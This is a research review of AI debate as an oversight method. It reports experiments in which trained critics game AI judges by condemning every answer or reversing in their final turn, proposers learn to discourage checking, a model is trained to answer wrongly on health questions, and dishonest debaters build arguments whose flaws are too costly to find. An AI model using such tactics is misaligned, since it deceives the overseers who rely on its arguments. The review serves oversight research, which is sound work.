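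More rounds can also slow learning, for reasons unrelated to who argues longest. Brown, Kirch and colleagues started with a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They then trained it through debates, instructing it to keep giving wrong answers only on health questions. Its accuracy on health questions recovered more slowly when the debates had more rounds.

The problem arose because improvement on other topics stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the questions. When the researchers raised that share to half, performance on both kinds of question recovered at the same rate. They suspect that longer transcripts make the two kinds of debate more different, so lessons from one apply less to the other. Stamina does not explain the problem, since the debaters carried out the instruction clumsily and the judges usually penalised them for it.

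### The price of short critiques

Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They also admit that their restriction has a drawback. A 150-word limit removes manipulative words, but it may also leave a critic unable to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation would have helped the judge.

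How serious this is depends on the task. A wrong solution to a competition problem often contains one decisive mistake that the critic can describe briefly. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had minimised an expression by plugging in a value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge then verified it at length. An explanation of a flaw in a large piece of software, or in a study whose errors matter only in combination, might not fit within such a limit, and the developers most interested in debate want to use it on that kind of work.

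The runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar peak accuracy, which is some evidence that space was not the main constraint in these experiments. If critics had been leaving out important explanations, the longer limits should have produced better results, unless the extra manipulation at 150 words cancelled out the benefit. With only one standard run at each limit, a small difference would have been easy to miss.

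Another experiment suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the judge. The researchers froze the proposer and used the real answers to reward the critic for being truthful. The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct, but it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too stubborn. For an honest critic, a longer word limit could not make up for either problem.

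A format with better theoretical guarantees can still have this problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a protocol in which one side breaks a claim into parts, the other estimates the probability that each part is true, and the first side chooses which part to pursue. Either the first side learned to exploit weak estimates, or the exchange stopped conveying any information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies that theory favours and those that training finds. But their models had only about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The first side also received at most 20 training updates, so the result is better evidence about very small models than about the protocol.

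### Winning without extra length

In another 2026 project, Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, and the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The proposer became more accurate during training, and with the weaker of two judges it did better than a proposer that had no critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, repeating that the work was incomplete or failed to meet the required standard. In the longer format, it sometimes agreed with the solution in its first critique, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

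Length does not seem to explain these wins. Every message was capped at 768 tokens (word fragments), or somewhat under 600 English words, and Wells and colleagues do not report that critiques grew longer. They blame the rules, which gave the critic no reward for honesty and always let it speak last. A limit of several hundred words can therefore restrict a critique's length and still leave the judge open to being swayed by its tone.

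The two projects differed in several ways that could have affected the outcome.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability from the start |
| Private reasoning | No limit | 768 tokens |
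| Critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or proposer in runs with a rebuttal | Critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the problems and the limit on private reasoning. The Qwen model could solve most of its problems when it could reason at length, and they believe this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, and one that can't reason for long will miss some of them. Rhetoric then becomes the easier way to earn votes. This is plausible, but the critiques were also several times longer than DeepMind's and the judges were different, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

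The proposer was able to improve while the judge was turning against correct answers because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced the ones that earned more than the group's average. If the judge accepted one correct solution in ten and one wrong solution in fifty, most correct solutions would lose, but they would still earn five times as much as wrong ones on average, and the proposer could learn from that difference. In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the critic may have won so consistently that no such difference remained.

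A biased judge can therefore still train a good proposer, as long as it is less biased against correct answers than against wrong ones. The same judge would be useless for settling a live debate, since it would reject nine out of ten correct answers. Developers can tolerate a good deal of judge hacking by the critic if they keep only the proposer's answers, but not if they rely on the judge's verdicts.

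## Do more rounds or more computation help the side that is wrong?

A word limit caps how much a debater writes in one turn, but not how many turns there are or how much computation goes into each. Extra rounds usually go to both sides, so they favor the wrong side only if it uses them better. Extra computation can go to one side alone, so it gives a better-funded debater a more direct way to win.

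### Longer debates for both sides

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues showed people one turn of argument for each answer in a first experiment and two turns in a second. Neither format made people more accurate. Results were better in 2023 and 2024, when debaters could quote from a passage the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues used this set-up in the human debates described earlier.

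In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models that argued over several rounds. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time when the debaters were optimised for persuasion, compared with 54% without a debate. Human judges did better than AI judges in every format.

The hidden passage probably explains more of this improvement than the number of rounds does. In 2024 Kenton and others extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat a judge working alone.

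*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also gave its debaters no private text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. Human judges chose an answer before and after reading, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers among 92 people. With three rounds of consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

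The same format had very different effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. Most of these judges started out far more accurate than the people, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

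The effect of debate also depended on the judge's prior beliefs. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, to hold a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. With a true belief, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The judge seems to have used whatever supported its existing view, and a longer debate might give it more such material. But every debate had three rounds, so the experiment can't show whether a fourth would have helped or hurt.

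More discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy either. When small groups of people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the accuracy of the group decision fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not their own was right.

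### What rebuttals add

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested the effect of length directly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by removing rounds and keeping everything else the same. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. In the full debate, both then made two rounds of speeches before a weaker judge ruled on the solution. In the short version, the judge ruled after the critic's opening statement.

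They scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for "incorrect", for example, is high only when those verdicts are usually right and the judge finds most of the incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly.

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. Removing the rebuttals from those debates made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The table shows the scores for one pairing on programming problems and for a rerun with a stronger judge.

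| What the judge read | Qwen3.5-35B judge | Qwen3.5-122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate with rebuttals | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The critic's opening speech brought the weaker judge up to the level of the stronger one, and later speeches added nothing. They may occasionally have done harm. In some debates where both sides agreed that the solution was correct, the judge accepted it after the opening but rejected it after the full exchange. In these cases the judge had often invented its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes. Under a simpler prompt that no longer pressed the judge to be sceptical, the full debate and the opening alone both scored 0.847.

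In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and debate did not help at any length. The judges also checked less when they saw a critic's argument. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had independently verified the solution in 67% of cases when it saw only the solution, 16% when it also saw the critic's opening, and 31% when it saw rebuttals as well. The rebuttals may have prompted more checking, but the verdicts did not improve.

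Giving the judge more one-sided argument did not help the way a critic did. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. The stronger judge's score barely changed, and the weaker judge's fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

These results are weak evidence about a dishonest debater that prolongs the argument, because the critic was free to agree with a correct solution. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiment, the researchers accepted that their format was not adversarial. Rebuttals probably help more when the critic has to attack every solution. In DeepMind's training runs, a reply from the proposer helped a weakened judge facing a bluffing critic.

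### Debates too short for their question

Comparing one round with three can also miss a benefit that appears only with ten rounds. In Kovařík and Carey's model, every argument truthfully reveals one fact. They prove that if the answer depends on at most *N* facts, *N* rounds are enough for the truth to win, because either debater can reveal all *N* facts on its own, whatever the other does.

With fewer rounds there is no such guarantee, and extra rounds may not help until very late. In the earlier example of ten conditions, each with an even chance of holding, the probability that all ten hold is 1 in 1,024 before anyone speaks. Each round, the honest debater reveals that one condition holds, which doubles the probability, while its opponent reveals irrelevant facts.

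| Rounds | Judge's probability that the true answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

Someone who compared one round with three would see almost no change and might conclude that length doesn't matter. The null result on rebuttals therefore applies best to problems like those in that experiment, where a single counterexample can settle the question.

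In the model, the advantage of speaking last also depends on the length of the debate. Suppose one debater wants the judge's final estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low. Let *F* be the estimate under best play when the debater who wants a high estimate speaks first, and *S* the estimate when that debater speaks second. Then *F* ≤ *S*, because the second speaker can respond to each move. In a short debate, *S* can be higher than *F*, but once there are enough rounds to reveal every relevant fact, both equal the true value and speaking last gives no advantage.

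These conclusions depend on debaters who never lie and a judge who interprets each fact perfectly. Real judges may find longer exchanges harder to follow. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions the best arguments from both sides might be too complex for the judge to understand, producing a stalemate. More rounds wouldn't necessarily resolve the stalemate.

### Buying persuasiveness with best-of-N

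Best-of-*N* uses extra computation to make a debater more persuasive without lengthening the debate. The debater writes *N* drafts, a model (often the judge itself) scores them, and only the highest-rated one enters the debate. Khan and colleagues used 16 drafts, so their debaters wrote about 16 times as much text as appeared in the debate.

Each extra draft helps less than the one before. If the drafts' scores are independent samples from one distribution, the best of *N* drafts falls on average at the *N*/(*N* + 1) quantile. A single draft is at the 50th percentile on average, the best of 16 at about the 94th, and the best of 32 at about the 97th.

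In a contest, the benefit of writing more drafts depends on how many the opponent writes. Suppose each draft, from either side, is equally likely to be the most persuasive, and the judge always favors the side that wrote the most persuasive one. If one side writes *N* drafts and the other writes *M*, the first side wins with probability *N*/(*N* + *M*). Sixteen drafts beat one 94% of the time, while 32 beat 16 two-thirds of the time, as do 3,200 against 1,600. A debater with twice its opponent's budget therefore keeps the same advantage however large both budgets become.

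This calculation doesn't account for which answer is correct. If lies are harder to defend, drafts for the correct answer will score higher on average, and a dishonest debater will need more drafts to do equally well. The calculation also leaves out the opponent's replies, as researchers often do when they select drafts. For example, the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used a stock sentence in place of the opponent when choosing the best argument.

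That project provides some direct evidence about unequal computation. The researcher ran a tournament between debaters with different numbers of drafts and amounts of training, and rated them by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. More drafts and more training each raised a debater's rating, and the two gains added together.

As described earlier, unequal skill between the debaters made the judge much less accurate, but a judge trained for 50 steps did noticeably better than an untrained one. The effect of superior resources therefore depends partly on the judge. But the debaters' ratings combine the effects of drafts and training, so they don't show how many extra drafts would cancel the advantage of being right.

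### Searching for solutions and critiques

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, varied the computation available to the proposer and the critic separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some formats, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, so the researchers used only 28 questions.

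With such a large pool, they could calculate what a debater would submit at any *N* without generating more text. If *r* is a solution's rank in the pool of 50, counting up from the worst, then best-of-N selects it with probability

(*r*/50)^*N* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*N*.

The first term is the chance that none of the *N* draws ranks above this solution, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. The judge's favourite solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *N* is 1 and 33% when *N* is 20.

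The effect of raising the proposer's *N* from 1 to 20 depended on the task. On visual puzzles with no critic, the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose by about 20 percentage points. On programming problems with no critic, the proposer won more often but fewer of its solutions were correct, because the extra computation went into finding wrong solutions that the judge rated highly.

Adding a critic countered this on the programming problems and also raised accuracy on formal proofs written in Lean, a language that software can check. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. To test whether the extra text alone could explain the gains, the group gave lone proposers enough additional thinking to match the longest debates. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

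Submitting the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference, on average, to the accuracy of the proposer's chosen solutions, and the change was within the margin of error. This is mildly reassuring, since generating ten times as many critiques didn't help the critic lead the proposer to worse answers. But the programming results come from only ten questions, and training can optimize a critic much more strongly than choosing among ten drafts can.

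The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the programming problems, a stronger search helped because the critic found an input on which the solution seemed to fail. In one of them, the program has to compute the expected number of steps for a walker that starts at the centre of a tree and moves at random until it has visited every point. The proposer had guessed a formula, which gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours and no other points. In one critique, the critic worked through this case and also got 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic said the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

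The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique correctly rejected the formula but gave another wrong figure. Best-of-N had selected a critique that looked decisive to the judge, and on this problem it happened to support the correct verdict. An equally confident miscalculation could lead the judge to reject a correct solution. On another problem, where even the best of the ten critiques contained no working counterexample, the stronger search made the proposer's chosen solutions less accurate.

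How a critic uses its computation also seems to matter. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest of the same number of critiques. A single misleading critique has less influence when its score is averaged with others than when it is picked as the harshest and used alone.

Private reasoning can also help an honest critic. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics had to look for flaws in front of the judge. They often raised several objections and realised that each was mistaken before finding a real error, and by then the judge had grown suspicious of them. A critic who could reason privately could have dropped the mistaken objections and started with the real error.

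### When one player searches harder

A 2026 extension of the image game from the 2018 proposal let researchers control each player's strength exactly. The proposer sees a whole picture and names what it shows. The proposer and an opponent then take turns uncovering squares until the judge has seen 4 of the 36. The researchers weakened a player by making it choose at random from a longer list of its best moves.

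The judge was a small image classifier that had learned from random squares and did not adapt to the players. Without an opponent, a stronger proposer gave worse answers because it chose whichever answer it could most easily convince the judge of. Its accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93.5% with random play to 90.4% with perfect play. On digits altered to remove simple visual cues, it fell from 94.7% to 72.0%. When both sides played perfectly, accuracy was 95.3% on the original digits and 93.0% on the altered ones.

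The researchers then made one player stronger than the other. A stronger opponent made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate on nearly every set of pictures, but it made the judge less accurate because the opponent chose squares to mislead the judge. A stronger proposer made the judge more accurate. As in the training runs, whether an imbalance does harm depends on which output developers use, the proposer's answer or the judge's verdict.

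In another set of tests, each format had its own trained judge, which saw the proposer's answer, and the same search budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per picture. Debate then had no clear advantage over consultancy. On ordinary digits, consultancy reached 94.4%, two-turn debates 93.3% to 94.1%, and four-turn debates only 88% to 89%.

The researchers had no clear explanation for the drop with four turns, but the way the search budget was divided may account for it. With two turns, each player could consider 36 pairs of squares (36 × 36 = 1,296). With four turns, a player could consider only six squares at a time (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296). In the tests with the untrained judge, when the players could search every possible move, four turns worked as well as two. Extra rounds may therefore increase the computation needed to play well, which would favor whichever side can search more deeply.

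### Stronger debaters and better-equipped judges

If both debaters get stronger together, their gains should mostly cancel out. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the general ability of debaters and judges on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The debaters' performance stayed flat as their ability rose, while the judge's performance improved with its own ability. They found this promising because it suggests that a capable judge can remain effective against very persuasive models. But that conclusion assumes that both debaters try to beat each other, and results from matched improvement don't show what happens when only one debater improves.

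Giving the judge more resources doesn't always hurt the dishonest side either. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small 2026 experiment in which two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional countries for three rounds. The judge could not read the descriptions of the countries, but it could ask another model whether the descriptions supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

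| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B judge | Llama 3 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Allowing a few checks made both judges worse. Sometimes the checking model wrongly rejected a true statement by the honest debater. In other cases the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of its case. The first problem is partly a flaw in the experiment, since a better checker would make fewer mistakes. The second could give a debater a reason to add true but irrelevant details. The perfect result with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates.

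### Testing unequal resources directly

No published experiment seems to give an honest and a dishonest debater different numbers of words or rounds while keeping everything else the same. The closest experiments each fall short of this comparison. DeepMind limited only the critic's words, but the critic and the proposer have different jobs. Liu and colleagues lengthened one side's case without letting the other side respond. Anthropic's tournament did not separate the effects of computation and training, and the image game had no arguments.

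A direct test would use the same model for both debaters and questions with known answers. Each debater would argue for the right answer in one debate and the wrong answer in another. The researchers would give one side two, four or eight times the other's budget and record how often the debater arguing for the wrong answer won. The most useful result would be the budget ratio at which that debater wins half the time. If the ratio were two, having twice the opponent's budget would cancel the advantage of being right, but if it were a hundred, resources would rarely decide a debate.

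Words, rounds, drafts and private reasoning would each need a separate test, because their break-even ratios could differ greatly. In tests of extra rounds, a debater that keeps talking after its opponent has run out of turns also gets the last word, so the side with fewer turns should sometimes speak last. Both debaters should know their budgets and have a chance to adapt to them.

Some of the questions should need many steps to settle, because a shortage of rounds is most likely to matter on those. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points would take about 400 debates on different questions, so testing four ratios for each of the four resources would take about 6,400. This would be affordable with AI judges and ordinary debaters, but a large project with human judges.

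## Can a judge be worn down?

An unequal word budget matters only if someone runs out of time to read. A judge who can't check every claim still has to give a verdict, which then depends on how the judge treats the claims nobody checked.

### What happens to unchecked claims

Suppose a judge has time to check five steps of a solution and picks them at random. A proposer defends a wrong solution with exactly one false step. The judge always finds that step if the solution has five steps, but only one time in ten if it has 50. Under a rule that accepts any solution the judge has not refuted, stretching the solution from five steps to 50 raises its chance of acceptance from zero to 90%.

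Now suppose the judge must reject a solution if any objection to it remains unresolved. The critic makes 50 baseless objections to a correct solution. The judge resolves only five, so the solution loses, though it would have won if the critic had made only those five. Unchecked material therefore helps the proposer when the judge accepts by default and the critic when the judge rejects by default.

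Each rule also gives the other side a reason to be brief. When the judge accepts by default, a critic who has found the false step should raise only that objection, because the judge will then certainly check it. If the critic adds 49 weaker objections, a judge who picks objections at random reaches the real one only a tenth of the time. When the judge rejects by default, a proposer who adds unnecessary steps gives the critic more to object to.

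The first calculation leaves out the opponent. A critic who can find the false step can point the judge to it, so the judge doesn't have to check the other 49. Length helps a dishonest proposer only if the critic can't find the flaw or the judge can't confirm it. A proposer facing 50 baseless objections has a harder task than that critic, because refuting one objection leaves the other 49 unanswered.

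A judge can have an unwritten default. The judge in DeepMind's training runs may have accepted text that nobody had refuted, which would help explain why it favored long solutions when there was no critic and long critiques when critics had no word limit.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office's explicit default is to accept an application. It presumes that the application meets the legal requirements, and an examiner who can't set out reasons for rejecting it must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, which includes reading it, searching earlier patents and publications, writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments.

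*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) measured what happens when patent examiners have less time. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time allowance by roughly 10% to 15%. Between the lowest and highest grades in the study, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for applications in artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for compound tools, one of the simplest fields.

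The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners were probably not receiving better ones. As the allowance fell by about half, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the researchers accounted for experience. Across the whole sample, examiners granted 68% of applications.

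The grant rate jumped when examiners were promoted and eventually fell in the years between promotions, even though pay kept rising. By their ninth year at the top grade, examiners' grant rate was over five percentage points lower than when they first reached it. This pattern suggests that examiners don't simply become more lenient with seniority or higher pay. Some promotions also reduce supervision, which could make examiners less careful, but the grant rate also rose after earlier promotions that left supervision unchanged.

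The examiners with less time searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which are especially slow to prepare. An examiner needs only one earlier document to show that an invention isn't new, but showing that it is obvious usually requires combining several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have put them together. Time pressure seems to have reduced the refutations that required several steps. A dishonest debater facing a hurried judge would do best with a flaw that takes several steps to refute.

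Some of the additional patents were probably mistakes. The patents that examiners granted after these promotions were less likely to also win approval in both Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This is good evidence of lower quality, although it assumes that the offices with more resources are right more often.

Granting a patent also takes the least work to write up, because it requires almost no justification, while even a weak rejection needs reasons and invites a reply. An applicant who receives a final rejection can restart the process with a new filing, which takes more of the examiner's time. Frakes and Wasserman did not measure how many patents applicants won by persisting. The examination they studied also has no opponent, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate.

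### Appeal courts with too many cases

An appeal court, by contrast, leaves the earlier ruling in place by default. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied what happened when a surge of immigration cases reached the US federal appeal courts from 2002 onwards. Two courts received most of the cases, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while caseloads at the other courts changed little.

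Huang looked at civil appeals, such as banking and copyright disputes, which were not part of the surge. The two busy courts also began to overturn lower courts less often in these cases. Had they changed only their immigration rulings, that might have meant the new cases were weaker. Part of the drop in civil reversals came from dismissing more appeals before a panel of judges considered them, and the rest came from fewer reversals among the remaining appeals.

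The extra work therefore helped whichever party had won in the lower court, whether or not it deserved to win. The parties in the civil cases had no control over the number of immigration appeals, but a debater that controls the judge's workload could try to produce the same effect deliberately if the default already favors its side.

Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean more wrong outcomes, because busy judges may have stopped correcting errors that made little difference, and there is no independent way to check which civil appeals were decided correctly. Huang still shows that the same kind of case can receive less scrutiny because unrelated cases are waiting behind it.

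### Parole decisions before a break

The best-known evidence that judges tire comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. Each judge led a board with a criminologist and a social worker, and the two boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests, according to the extract in Good Authority's *Jerome Frank vindicated*. A late-morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions.

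The chance of a favorable parole ruling fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65% after the break. Refusing parole keeps things as they are, so the pattern looks like tired judges falling back on the default. The researchers cautiously suggested mental depletion as a cause.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that the order of cases was not random. The boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers towards the end of a session, and those prisoners were less likely to get parole anyway. Rulings could therefore become harsher through a session even if the judges stayed equally alert.

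Glöckner (2023) used simulations to show that scheduling could have a similar effect. Favorable rulings took longer than refusals. A judge with ten minutes left before lunch will hear a case they expect to refuse in five minutes, but may leave one they expect to take 15 minutes for the start of the next session. Over many days, this puts refusals at the end of sessions and favorable rulings at the beginning, without any judge getting tired.

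Neither objection proves that fatigue had no effect, but together they leave its size very uncertain. The patent and appeal studies, which concern a shortage of time rather than tiredness, are better evidence for a debate designer. The remedies also differ, since a break may help a tired judge but won't give a judge with ten hours enough time to read 20 hours of material.

### Twice as many papers for STOC

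AI has recently worsened this shortage for reviewers of scientific papers. In early November 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The total exceeded their forecast of 1,200 to 1,600, even though they had limited each author to five submissions.

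The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to read if only one member read each paper. STOC reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also rose, from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field.

Flooding a selective conference with papers gives an author more chances to get one accepted. It doesn't help any particular paper, because the conference normally rejects a paper that convinces nobody. Suppose hurried reviewers mistakenly accept 5% of weak papers, and their mistakes are independent. An author who submits five weak papers then has a 23% chance of getting at least one accepted, and an author who submits 50 has a 92% chance. A cap on submissions limits this advantage even if reviewers get no more accurate.

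STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but a person has to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November would count as withdrawn, so the number under review may be lower than 1,665.

The video makes each submission more work for its authors without requiring more of reviewers' time. Watching a video for every listed paper would take roughly 550 to 830 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any. They may also reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, which is much quicker than finding an error in a long proof. A correct paper can therefore lose because its authors explained it badly.

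The increase in submissions doesn't show that the papers are worse. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, is becoming more common. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027. A lower acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because the conference has limited room and might turn away good papers.

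Reviewing may also come to take less effort. In *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (2025), Cohen-Addad and Woodruff describe a Google system that helped authors check their papers before submitting them to STOC 2026. For 2027, STOC allows reviewers to use language models, though people remain responsible for the decisions. The pressure on reviewers will ease if the effort needed to check a paper falls as quickly as the effort needed to write one.

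Even a correct paper can be very hard to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a version that software could check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the problem, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A judge who treated unreadability as a sign of error would have rejected a true result. A judge can accept a machine-checked proof without following every step, but most questions people might put to a debate have no such check.

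### AI judges and long debates

An AI judge doesn't get tired. A model that receives no further training and starts each debate afresh handles the thousandth one as it would have handled the first. It can still do worse as a single debate gets longer, because it loses accuracy on long inputs or because it can do only a limited amount of checking.

Hong, Troynikov and Huber's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 language models on simple tasks, such as finding a fact in a text or copying out a list of words. The models became less reliable as the inputs grew, even though the tasks stayed otherwise similar. Passages that resembled the right answer without containing it lowered accuracy further, and a debater could supply such passages on purpose. But finding a fact is easier than judging an argument, and newer models may cope better with long inputs, so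 the result doesn't show how long a debate has to be before the judge becomes less accurate.

The amount of reasoning a judge can write is a separate limit, because a judge may read every word accurately and still have too little room to check the claims. A judge that can write 2,000 words of reasoning has more than three words for each word of a 600-word debate, but only one for every three words of a 6,000-word debate. Developers can raise this limit by paying for more computation.

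A judge that can check claims won't necessarily do so. In DeepMind's runs without a critic, the judge checked less and less as the proposer learned to discourage checking. An AI judge can therefore become less careful without anything like fatigue.

Developers could instead divide a long debate into separate statements and have a fresh copy of the judge check each one. This keeps every input short, and the amount of checking grows only in proportion to the number of statements. But it misses contradictions between statements that each look reasonable alone. The judge could find these by comparing every pair, but *n* statements make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten statements make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, so a debater that writes ten times as much can create about 110 times as much checking.

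An opponent can spare the judge most of that work by naming the two statements that conflict, so the judge only has to compare those two. Some theoretical protocols rely on similar help to guarantee that the judge has to read very little. The judge saves no work if the opponent can't find the conflict either.

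## Can a false argument be made too expensive to refute?

An opponent can save the judge work only by finding the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, described the "obfuscated arguments problem" in *Debate update* (2020). They reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw the opponent can't find, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong.

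### Physics debates between people

Researchers found the problem in experiments where people stood in for the AI systems, which Barnes described on Filan's podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021). Debaters who knew physics argued about physics problems before judges, who were online workers and knew much less. The debaters looked for ways to win under the rules, and the researchers changed the rules when dishonest tactics worked. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were careful readers who still needed the debaters' help.

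The researchers found remedies for many dishonest tactics. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections, and one disputed claim went forward to the next round. A dishonest debater could also keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question whenever it could choose what to discuss next, so the researchers deducted a small part of a debater's score for making that choice.

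Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after these changes. In the structured debates, an answer rests on a tree of sub-claims, each supported by others. As in the 2018 proposal, the debate follows a single path down the tree to a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The result counts as evidence about the whole tree, but it is weak evidence if the opponent was guessing where to look.

Barnes and Christiano found they could apparently build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One argument was a tree of questions in which the wrong answer, "It speeds up", followed from answering yes to two sub-questions, which led to further ones. At the early branches of the tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

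A simple physics problem shows how an expert can end up in this position. Suppose a ball moves on the end of a string that is winding around a fixed pole, with no friction or gravity. Does the ball speed up? A physicist can quickly answer no, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion and so can't change its speed. The opponent then presents a long calculation of forces that ends with the ball moving faster. The physicist knows the calculation contains an error, but the shortcut doesn't show which line is wrong.

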